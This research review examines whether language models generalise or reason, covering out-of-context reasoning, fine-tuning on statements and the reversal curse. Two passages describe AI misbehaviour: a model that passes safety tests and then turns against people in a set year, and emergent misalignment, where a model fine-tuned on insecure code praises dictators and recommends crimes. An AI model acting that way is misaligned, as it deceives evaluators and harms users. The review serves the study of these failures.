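# Do large language models really generalise and reason? Evidence from fine-tuning and tests of logical consistency

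## What would show that a language model generalises or reasons?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Such models answer questions, write computer code and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about how they do this, and mostly about whether it involves generalising or reasoning. A model generalises when it correctly handles a case that its training text did not contain. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) takes a broad definition of reasoning from the study of people, in which reasoning means drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge.

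### How a model learns and answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, it gives nearly all of the probability to "Paris". To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it and predicts again. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that this probability combines everything that might lead a person to continue in a certain way, from grammar and habit to knowledge of the world. A plausible continuation is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

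Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model makes such predictions across a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A model might learn this way that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further by training the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For example, in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short sentences about fictional celebrities, including a director named Daphne Barrington.

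After that fine-tuning, anything the model has retained about Barrington is stored in its weights. If a user instead pastes the sentence about her into the prompt, the fact is in the context, the text the model reads when it answers. Much of the evidence depends on whether a fact is in the weights or in the context.

Experimenters can also examine the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tests how close a chatbot is to giving medical advice by comparing the probability that its reply begins with "Sure" to the probability that it begins with "Sorry". The usual measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "Sure" rises from 1% to 2% and "Sorry" accounts for the rest, the log-odds rise from about −4.6 to −3.9. Someone reading a handful of replies would not notice this shift, but it is measurable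 when averaged over many prompts.

A model may also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for 17 × 6, it might write that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, and then answer 102. The written steps become part of the context, so later tokens can depend on them. In out-of-context reasoning, by contrast, the model draws a conclusion from facts that it learned in training and that are not in the prompt, without writing out any steps. For example, a model might learn from separate documents who directed a film and which prize the film won. It would be reasoning out of context if it was then asked who directed the film that won the prize and immediately named the director.

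### Parrots, rules and one-way learning

The best-known sceptical view comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. People write with an intention and some picture of the reader, and readers are so used to this that they supply coherence even when there is no intention behind the text. They also note that earlier models' high scores on tests of understanding depended on spurious cues, which researchers could expose by editing the test data. In a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) repeated the central claim that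 an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form.

Taken strictly, Bender's thesis is about meaning. A pocket calculator adds correctly without access to meaning. A model could likewise follow valid rules of inference over forms alone, and it would then pass a test of reasoning even if Bender is right about meaning.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", a version of the stochastic parrot claim which holds that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns are enough to explain what models do. They described invented languages whose rules run against the habits of ordinary text, gave no examples of correct output, and asked several models to follow the rules. The outputs moved in the direction the instructions required, and some matched a difficult translation key exactly. These results count against the strong hypothesis,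 but Zimmerman and colleagues stress that they show only that some models can do this. Performance varied a good deal between models, and the researchers claim no human-like understanding. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) draws a bolder conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that models that work through problems in writing have learned reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating successful reasoners and refining the imitation, perhaps without fully grasping the concepts involved.

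Other researchers hold that models learn abstract rules, and that the mechanisms behind this can be found inside the model. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sequences of three tokens in which the third repeats either the first (the pattern ABA) or the second (ABB). The model saw two complete examples and had to finish a third. If it saw "lamp river lamp", "stone cup stone" and then "glove tree", the correct next word would be "glove". The researchers drew the tokens at random so that the model could not rely on associations between particular words. The open model Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

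They then traced the computation through the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers convert each token into a role, A or B, based on which other tokens it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the token that fills that role. This looks much like working with variables. But the rule is very simple and the examples are in the model's context, so the result doesn't show what happens with facts stored in the weights.

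A third view addresses that gap by proposing that models generalise in some directions and fail in others. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" does not produce A when asked about B (the reversal curse), although it can easily reverse the statement when it appears in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) offers a broader account by analogy with animal memory. Slow learning, which changes a network's weights, may stay tied to the task or format in which the material was learned, while recall of particular episodes allows more flexible use of it. If this is right, whether a model can reason depends on whether the fact is in its weights or in the prompt, and on the direction of the question. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, since a network might apply abstract rules to text in its prompt and still store facts in a rigid form.

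### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

Suppose a prompt states that every box in a room is red and that a certain box is in the room, and the model replies that the box is red. The same puzzle may have appeared in its pretraining data, or the model may have repeated the only colour in the prompt, or it may have applied the general statement to the particular box. The reply would be the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

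Li and Webb (2026) deliberately created this ambiguity in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied how well a token's identity predicted its role. At one extreme, any token could appear as A or B. At the other, half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising each token's role. All the networks got nearly perfect scores on test items like those in training.

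The researchers then reversed the roles. Among networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, those trained without the giveaway coped with the reversal and those trained with the full giveaway failed. Networks with larger vocabularies coped either way. Li and Webb also replaced the networks' internal signal for one role with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched to the one that the opposite rule requires. It switched 98% of the time in networks trained without the giveaway and almost never in those trained with all of it. The experiment shows that a network can score almost perfectly despite having learned the wrong thing, but it used small models and an artificial task, so it doesn't show how often commercial systems take such shortcuts.

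Memorisation is harder to rule out in large models, because outsiders seldom know what the pretraining text contained. One test keeps a familiar task but changes its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports that accuracy fell consistently under changed rules, even where a separate check indicated that the model had understood the change. In some arithmetic settings, accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-zero. In most cases, though, the models still did better than chance. Critics also tested analogies between strings of letters using a rearranged alphabet, and reported that models failed. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models can solve the rearranged problems too. These results fit a mixture of recall and some transferable skill better than either alone.

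Testing models on harder problems does not remove the ambiguity. Models now solve very hard problems, and their scores have risen even on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The current dispute is therefore about how models reach their answers and how reliably they do so.

### Testing with invented facts

To control for memorisation, researchers can fine-tune a model on false or fictitious statements that cannot have appeared in its pretraining text, then ask about a consequence that the statements imply but do not contain. They ask the same question of a second model whose training was the same except that it lacked those statements. Any systematic difference between the two models' answers then comes from the statements. Meinke and Evans, for example, trained one model only on sample conversations and another on the same conversations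 plus general statements about how the chatbot should behave.

A test of generalisation or reasoning has to use questions that differ from the training text. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) explains that a test on the demonstrations used in fine-tuning could not separate reasoning from recall. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, for example, one can instead train the model on those two effects and test it on the effect of X on Z.

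Passing such a test shows that training on a statement changed more than the model's ability to repeat it. Controls are needed to tell whether the change amounts to inference or only word association. If the statements often place "female" near "Italy", a model may become more likely to write "female" after "Italy" through association alone, so Meinke and Evans also tried statements that avoided the target word or named cities instead of the country. Even with good controls, a pass doesn't show when the model made the inference. The model may have derived the consequence during fine-tuning and stored it, or it may have retrieved the statement and worked out the consequence when asked.

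Failure is harder to interpret. It shows that training did not make the consequence available for that kind of question, but the model may still have the relevant logic. The reversal curse is the clearest example, because models that fail to draw a conclusion from a fact learned in fine-tuning do draw it when the fact is in the prompt. The result can also depend on the measure, since a fine-tuned model may never write the right name and yet give it a higher probability than before. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning set, and found no detectable difference.

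### Testing with linked questions

The other test needs no training. A researcher asks a model several logically related questions and checks whether its answers fit together, a property known as logical consistency. For example, "Did the bridge open before the station?" and "Did the station open after the bridge?" must receive the same answer. The first question and "Did the bridge open on the same day as the station, or later?" must receive opposite answers. Using both kinds of pair helps because a model that answered "yes" to everything would pass the first kind and fail the second. Answering by coin toss would give consistent answers to half the pairs on average, so a raw consistency score, the share of related sets of questions on which the answers fit, means little without that baseline.

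This method can expose errors without an answer key. If the model's answers about the bridge and the station conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves less, because the model may have memorised the two answers separately or answered consistently from a false date. Consistent answers across many unfamiliar sets of questions would be better evidence that the answers depend on common information, though they still wouldn't show how the model combined it.

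A model that contradicts itself may still be able to reason. Song and colleagues distinguish failure at a task from apparent success that is unstable, and they collect studies in which logically equivalent prompts with different wording led to different results. The instability may come from the wording or from randomness in how the model picks tokens. Repeating the identical prompt many times gives an estimate of the effect of randomness. Zimmerman and colleagues took precautions against both in their work on invented languages, collecting 50 separate outputs for each model and rule and using three wordings of the prompt for nearly every rule.

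### What a model has inferred and what it writes

Both tests infer a model's conclusions from its output, but developers first train a model to predict what people would write, which is not always true or logically valid. Berglund and colleagues therefore say that even if a model in their experiment had inferred "B is A", it might not "tell us" when prompted. An example from Meinke and Evans shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trained on scientific papers that predict warming, and on many weather reports from 2023, must write a weather report for London in 2050. If it produces temperatures typical of 2023, it may have failed to connect the papers with the report, or it may have made the connection and still predicted the text that most resembles past reports.

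Training after pretraining can widen the gap between what a model knows and what its answers show. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the families of real celebrities, but they suspected that OpenAI had trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, in which case its answers would understate what it knew. They therefore repeated the test on models that had only been pretrained.

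The caveat has limits, however. People often state a fact in both orders, sometimes within one document, so a good predictor that has learned "A is B" should give "B is A" a higher probability, whether or not it has inferred anything. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase, so the models fell short even at predicting text.

A model can also write a sound argument that played little part in producing its answer, because a chain of thought is predicted text like any other. Looking inside the network, as Yang and colleagues did, might reveal an inference that the model didn't write down, or show that a written one didn't contribute to the answer. But the researcher first needs a fairly exact idea of what that inference would look like.

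## Does training on a statement change what a model says about its consequences?

A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse medical questions can fine-tune it on examples of refusals, or on sentences stating that chatbots refuse such questions. Real training data contain both kinds of text, which sometimes conflict. Meinke and Evans made them conflict on purpose to test whether a general statement influences a model even when its training examples contradict the statement.

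A safety concern motivated this research. Suppose a model's pretraining text predicts that AI systems will turn against people in 2028, while its fine-tuning data show only harmless behaviour from earlier years. If statements can outweigh examples, the model might pass every safety test and then behave differently in 2028.

### Refusals against statements

The main experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (weights). The demonstrations were short exchanges about 16 body parts and 16 everyday objects. The assistant began with "Sorry" and refused when the user asked about an infected ear, but began with "Sure" and gave advice when the user asked about a broken chair.

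For each run, the researchers picked four body parts and four objects at random and removed their demonstrations, which left 24. They then added statements about these eight, with 200 phrasings of each kind. For two of the body parts and two of the objects, the statements said that chatbots should answer questions. For the other four, they said that chatbots should refuse. None of the statements looked like a conversation.

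A model trained only on the demonstrations treated held-out body parts and objects correctly 95% of the time. Its median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts, so a statement in favour of medical advice had to counteract a strongly learned pattern.

To measure the influence of the statements, Meinke and Evans define the direction-adjusted effect. For a single question it is:

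effect = s × (L₂ − L₁)

L₁ is the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" in the model trained only on demonstrations, and L₂ is the same quantity in the model also trained on the statements. The sign s is +1 if the statement calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal, so the effect is positive whenever the model moved in the direction the statement calls for. For example, if a statement calls for refusing questions about lamps and the probability of "Sure" falls from 89% to 82%, the log-odds fall by about 0.57 and the effect is +0.57.

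Over 20 runs, the mean effect was an increase of 0.58 in the log-odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. An increase of 0.58 multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8, so a probability of 1% would rise to about 1.8%.

Meinke and Evans describe the same shift as a move from 1% to 3%. That would take a change in log-odds of about 1.1, nearly twice the mean they measured. Even the top of their confidence interval only raises 1% to about 2.5%. The statistical finding still holds, but their description overstates a weak effect. After training on the statements, a model that started at 1% would still refuse about 98 times in 100.

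### Teachers, weather and model size

The researchers also designed a task that didn't need a chatbot, so that they could compare models of different sizes. Models wrote short profiles of teachers after prompts such as "Teacher from Spain:", and each profile began with "Male" or "Female". In one version of the 300 training profiles, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women; another version reversed the proportions. Statements then described countries that had no profiles, saying for example that almost all teachers in Italy are women. With the first version, a model that followed only the profiles would make about 20% of Italian teachers women, compared with about 90% for a model that followed only the statement.

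The models fell in between, mostly closer to the profiles. In OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, the mean effect was 0.52, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%. In Llama-2 7B it was 1.46, which would raise 20% to just over 50%.

Model size made surprisingly little difference. The effect was 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model, which has about 330 million parameters, and 0.52 in a model some 500 times larger. The gap nearly vanished when Meinke and Evans added accurate statements about countries that did have profiles to the training set, as evidence that the statements were reliable. The effect was then 0.61 in the smallest model and 0.64 in the largest. Llama-2 13B showed a smaller effect than Llama-2 7B. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on statements, but these results gave that idea little support. All of these models date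 from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how size affects today's systems.

In a third task, GPT-3 learned to write weather reports in which rain became steadily more or less likely from January to October. Statements described one of the two remaining months as sunny and the other as rainy. The mean effect was 0.34, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 26% (the paper's conversion is correct here). The effect was nearly the same (0.33) when rainy and sunny months alternated, but with alternating years it was −0.01, give or take 0.22. That figure comes from only four runs, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the influence of statements clearly doesn't show up in every task.

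### Was it keyword matching?

Meinke and Evans balanced the wording of the statements to guard against simple word association. Roughly half of the statements in favour of women said that a country had hardly any male teachers, so the wrong word appeared near the country's name about as often as the right one.

They then removed the overlap altogether by replacing "male" and "female" with "men" and "women", and the effect in the largest GPT-3 model fell from 0.52 to 0.35. When the statements named only large cities and the test named the country, it fell to 0.22. When the statements named the country and the test named its capital, it was 0.31. In another variation, each profile gave the teacher's name before the gender, so Llama-2 7B had to choose a man's or a woman's name before it reached the word "Male" or "Female", but the effect was still 0.87.

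These tests make exact word matching an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out association between meanings, since "women" and "female" are related in meaning, as are Rome and Italy. In the test with city names, statements about teachers in a country's largest cities make a similar pattern in the whole country likely but don't entail it, as Meinke and Evans acknowledge. The models shifted anyway, so they seem to have moved towards what the statements made plausible, whether or not it followed logically.

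### Conclusions that no document states

Models can also use out-of-context reasoning to infer a general fact from particular cases. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". No document identified City 50337, but the distances together implied that it was Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not rely on nearby places or on exact figures it had memorised. When asked for the city's real name, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

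The researchers found similar abilities with less familiar material. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition, even for functions such as x + 883 that are probably rare in pretraining text. The researchers also trained models on the results of coin flips and asked them whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. The answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. That difference was enough to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

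The models did worse when they had to combine such facts. They beat the baseline by only 6% on questions that required composing two of the learned functions, and by 20% on questions that required adding or subtracting them. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially for complex structures.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested abduction, which is inference from an observation to its best explanation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked it to name that chatbot.

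With at least one German reply as an example, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time with no examples, so the German replies account for only part of the result. The model failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it became less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Only one of the six combinations of chatbot and model succeeded, which is weak evidence for a general ability.

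A second experiment tested how the descriptions affected later learning. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had earlier learned the chatbot descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The first model's tendency to call itself Axolotl rose at first but then fell below its starting level. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions during training. The earlier statements clearly sped up learning, but the changing name makes it doubtful that the model was using a stable conclusion about its identity.

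### Learning to run a program from its code

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, set a task that is much harder to solve by association. They generated short programs from loops, conditions and arithmetic, fine-tuned models on the code, and asked them for a program's output on a given input. A model can't produce the right number just by associating the program's name with its code.

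The more successful method trained a model in two stages. The first stage used the code of 100 programs, with examples of each one running. The second used only the code of 100 new programs. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then gave the right output for the new programs 37% of the time, up from zero before this training. Either stage alone produced little or no success.

Training on a program's code did not by itself teach the model to run the program. The model first had to learn, in the first stage and from other programs, how code in its training data relates to the answers expected of it. This may partly explain why the effects in "Tell, Don't Show" were so small, since most of its training sets contained no examples that agreed with the statements. When Meinke and Evans included statements that matched their examples, the effect grew in the teacher task but shrank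 slightly in the medical task.

After the first stage, training on a program's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it running. In another test, GPT-4o learned ciphers either from code or from examples that mostly used a few common letter shifts. The model that learned from examples did worse on other shifts, while the one that learned from code performed more evenly across shifts, as one would expect if the code had taught it a general rule.

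Models were more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps. In doing so, they may be recalling the code and then working through it in context, which is not purely out-of-context reasoning. But they also had some success without written steps. In a separate task, models learned invented grammars from their rules and then produced sentences without writing out steps. These sentences were valid far more often than random strings of words would be. In all these cases, models were more reliable when the instructions were in the prompt.

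### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects far from its training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that selecting the questions inflated the higher figure.

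*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code presented as educational material. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce it. Something about writing flawed code for a user who had not asked for it seems to have made the difference.

Other datasets look harmless. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, cites an experiment in which a model learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as though it came from the nineteenth century. Terry tried to produce a political shift in a similar way by fine-tuning one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 answers naming favourite sports teams from coastal American states, and another on 99 answers naming teams from the South. He expected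 the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

Terry asked each model to rate its support for nine political positions, such as gay marriage and gun rights, from 0 to 9. Both fine-tuned models moved away from the original model, but in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative lean. For instance, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. He suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. Training another model to give opinions with no regional association would help to separate these explanations from any effect of the teams.

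A similar experiment with fuller answers did find the expected split. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays and food. Their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on musical tastes had a comparable effect. The results may differ because those answers conveyed a whole character, such as a conservative, working-class lover of country music, whereas Terry's gave only the name of a team. However, the two experiments also used different models.

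### Entailment or association?

None of these broad changes follows logically from the training data. A person can write insecure code and oppose dictators, or prefer low taxes and care about forests. But insecure code given without warning is evidence about its author. On one account of emergent misalignment, the model uses its training text as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, and updates its representation of that author. On a rival account, the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because the adjustments that make insecure code more likely also happen to affect other behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the cause is still unsettled.

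The control with educational material favours the first account, because the same code led to different behaviour when it implied a different intention. But one result from Graham and colleagues is hard to explain this way. They asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Models trained on right-leaning answers preferred right, clockwise and starboard, and models trained on left-leaning answers preferred left and anticlockwise. This looks like association, because right-wing economics is no evidence about which way to turn, and the two senses of "right" share little more than a word.

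Research on the internals of models also suggests a simpler mechanism than step-by-step inference. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many published cases, fine-tuning had essentially added a constant steering vector. This is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, whatever the prompt, that pushes its output towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly could produce the same surprising generalisation. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same analysis to insecure code.

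A constant push is a natural explanation for a model that becomes generally more malicious or more Victorian, but it fits "Tell, Don't Show" less well. Meinke and Evans trained each model on statements that favoured women in some countries and men in others. If fine-tuning had made "Female" more likely everywhere by 0.5, the effect would be +0.5 for the first group of countries and −0.5 for the second, and the average would be zero. The measured averages were positive, so the models must have linked particular statements to particular countries. This argument isn't conclusive, because Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector was enough even for a task that seemed to require different behaviour in different conditions. A constant push seems even less able to explain how a model could run 100 different programs.

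Even when a model uses particular facts, it may be following likelihood rather than logic. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns "birds include eagles" and must then judge whether eagles are a type of bird. If the training data also say that eagles have wings, the model may reach the answer "associatively if not logically". *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studies such inferences, which are usually right but not guaranteed, such as guessing from a writer's French schooling that her native language is French. It finds that some facts support new inferences, while the model can recall others but does not generalise from them. Whether a fact supported new inferences was predicted better by how easily a simple linear formula could read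 it from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning than by how well the model could recall it.

Imran and colleagues propose questions for the chatbot experiment that would help to separate reasoning from association. If German text merely activates the name "Pangolin", the model should struggle when asked which chatbot would not have written the text, or whether the chatbot is named after an amphibian. They did not report results for such questions.

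### When does the inference happen?

Meinke and Evans leave open whether their models worked out the consequences during fine-tuning or only when answering, since their data fit either mechanism.

The coin experiment suggests that the model makes the inference during training. The researchers calculated that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. A model that made the inference only when answering would have to recall and average more than a hundred flips. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt without letting it write out its reasoning, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. If the model couldn't draw the conclusion from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from memory. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, the researchers had chosen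 tasks that suited fine-tuning, and GPT-4 did better with examples in the prompt.

A model has to do at least some of the work of running a program when it answers, because it doesn't know the input before then. Cook and colleagues also reversed their two training stages, so that models first saw the code of every program and then saw examples of only some programs running. The models became able to run programs they had never seen an example of. They could hardly have worked out how to run those programs when they first learned the code, since they gained the ability later, from training on other programs. Cook and colleagues think the later training activated knowledge the models already had. The reversed order worked less well on the grammars, and on real programming problems it did no better than training on the examples alone.

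The two mechanisms can also work together. When Treutlein and colleagues asked what people eat in City 50337, the models gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives. During fine-tuning, the models had probably learned which city this was, and when asked, they could then have retrieved facts about its food learned before fine-tuning. This is easier than chaining two facts that were both new in fine-tuning, which models often fail to do.

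## Why does a model trained on "A is B" fail when asked about B?

With suitable training, a model can run a program whose code it saw only during fine-tuning. The reversal curse is therefore surprising, because models miss a far simpler inference, that if Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Researchers have since tried to explain and remove the curse.

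### Two experiments with reversed facts

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in the Barrington example. Another 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that facts of this kind can be turned around. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked about the one-way facts in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

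| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly a result of requiring an exact match, which is harder to achieve for a long description than for a name. This does not explain the low reverse scores. The correct name also did not become more likely than a random one. In 11 of 12 training runs, the random name was slightly more likely on average, but the difference was never significant.

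In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". They trained some models on instructions that gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and others on instructions that gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 100.

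Llama-1 models answered more than 80% of these questions correctly when the instructions had put the question first, but less than 7% when the answer came first. The researchers attribute those few correct answers to chance, because a model that repeats a related answer from its training will occasionally be right. The failure is striking because the models had trained on 1,000 examples that paired a reversed instruction with the behaviour it called for.

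Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make reversal work. None of the following helped:

- different learning rates and batch sizes, in both GPT-3 and Llama
- larger models, up to 175 billion parameters
- other facts that appeared in both orders
- many paraphrases of each fact, and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents
- questions and answers in place of plain statements
- prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a set of numbers that it reads before the prompt.

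All of these kept ordinary next-token prediction.

### What next-token training rewards

Suppose the training text is "Barrington directed Journey", and that each word is one token. Training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log p(Barrington) − log p(directed | Barrington) − log p(Journey | Barrington directed)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term makes the model more likely to begin a text with "Barrington", whatever the text is about. The last term rewards the model for predicting the film from the director. No term contains the probability of "Barrington" given "Journey", so the update doesn't depend on whether the model could later name the film's director. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic". It may add information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but it need not add information about Barrington to the representation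 of the film.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse this failure in a very simple model. In the simplest case, the model is a table of scores, with one row for each token it might read and one column for each token that might follow. Training on "Barrington" followed by "Journey" raises the score for "Journey" in Barrington's row, but a question about Journey uses Journey's row, which has not changed. With 100 tokens and every score at 0, each token has a 1% probability of coming next. If training raises that one score to 10, "Journey" follows "Barrington" with a probability above 99%, while the probability that "Barrington" follows "Journey" is still 1%.

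Real models don't keep a separate row for each token, so Zhu and colleagues also studied tokens represented by long random vectors (lists of numbers), which overlap slightly. They proved that the loss on the reversed pair stays high even as the training loss becomes very small, and even if the training data contain other pairs in both orders. They reached a similar result for a one-layer transformer, the simplest version of the network most language models use. Their analysis also predicts that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" will struggle to get from A to C unless it writes out the step in between.

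Changing the loss to reward both directions could introduce a different error. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". Many sentences of the form "A is B" don't reverse, so a good learner has to work out which ones do.

### Is it a failure of logic?

If A and B are the same person, "B is A" follows from "A is B" by the symmetry of identity, so a model that learns only the first has in that sense failed to make a deduction. But when Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it 97% to 100% of the time, so the models did not lack the ability to reverse a sentence.

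This test is easy, though, because the prompt contains the right name, and a model can find it by matching the description and copying the words beside it. Success shows that the model can use a sentence in its prompt in either direction, which doesn't require understanding that A and B are the same thing.

The failure looks more like a retrieval problem. A phone book lists every pair of name and number, but it is easy to find a number from a name and very hard to find a name from a number. A fact stored under "Barrington" may be just as hard to retrieve from the title of her film. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models that can't produce a name may still pick it from a list. This fits the retrieval explanation because the list supplies the name under which the model stored the fact.

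People have some trouble with reversed order too. Most can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found backward recall harder. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. Other research found that primates often fail to carry a generalisation from one temporal order to the other.

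These comparisons are limited because reciting a list backwards means reversing a whole sequence, whereas naming a film's director means recalling a single association. People are also slower or less accurate in reverse, while the fine-tuned models did no better than chance. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect that stark.

### Can this kind of network learn to reverse at all?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers trained on next-token prediction can learn reversal, although the theory of Zhu and colleagues might suggest that they never can. They gave each person and each relation its own trainable vector, so the network did not have to process names. They trained it on both directions of many facts and one direction of the rest, then tested it on the missing directions.

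Ordinary transformers did this well, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.975. This measure is 1 if the correct answer always comes first among the candidates and 0.5 if it always comes second. Training could change the vectors in these models, whereas the simplest proof by Zhu and colleagues keeps them fixed.

Wang and Sun then gave each person a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and trained transformers on the names in the usual way. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth. They connect this failure to the binding problem, the question of how a brain or a network combines scattered information into one concept, and propose two causes.

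The first is inconsistency. A network uses its early layers to represent a person it is reading about and its late layers to represent a person it is about to name, and nothing forces the two representations to match. What the network learns about Barrington as the subject of a sentence may therefore have no connection to its representation of Barrington as a possible answer.

The second is entanglement. Similar names activate some of the same units in the network, so learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another. For two people a and b, a training step changes the representation of a by roughly:

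change in a = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α·β) g_b

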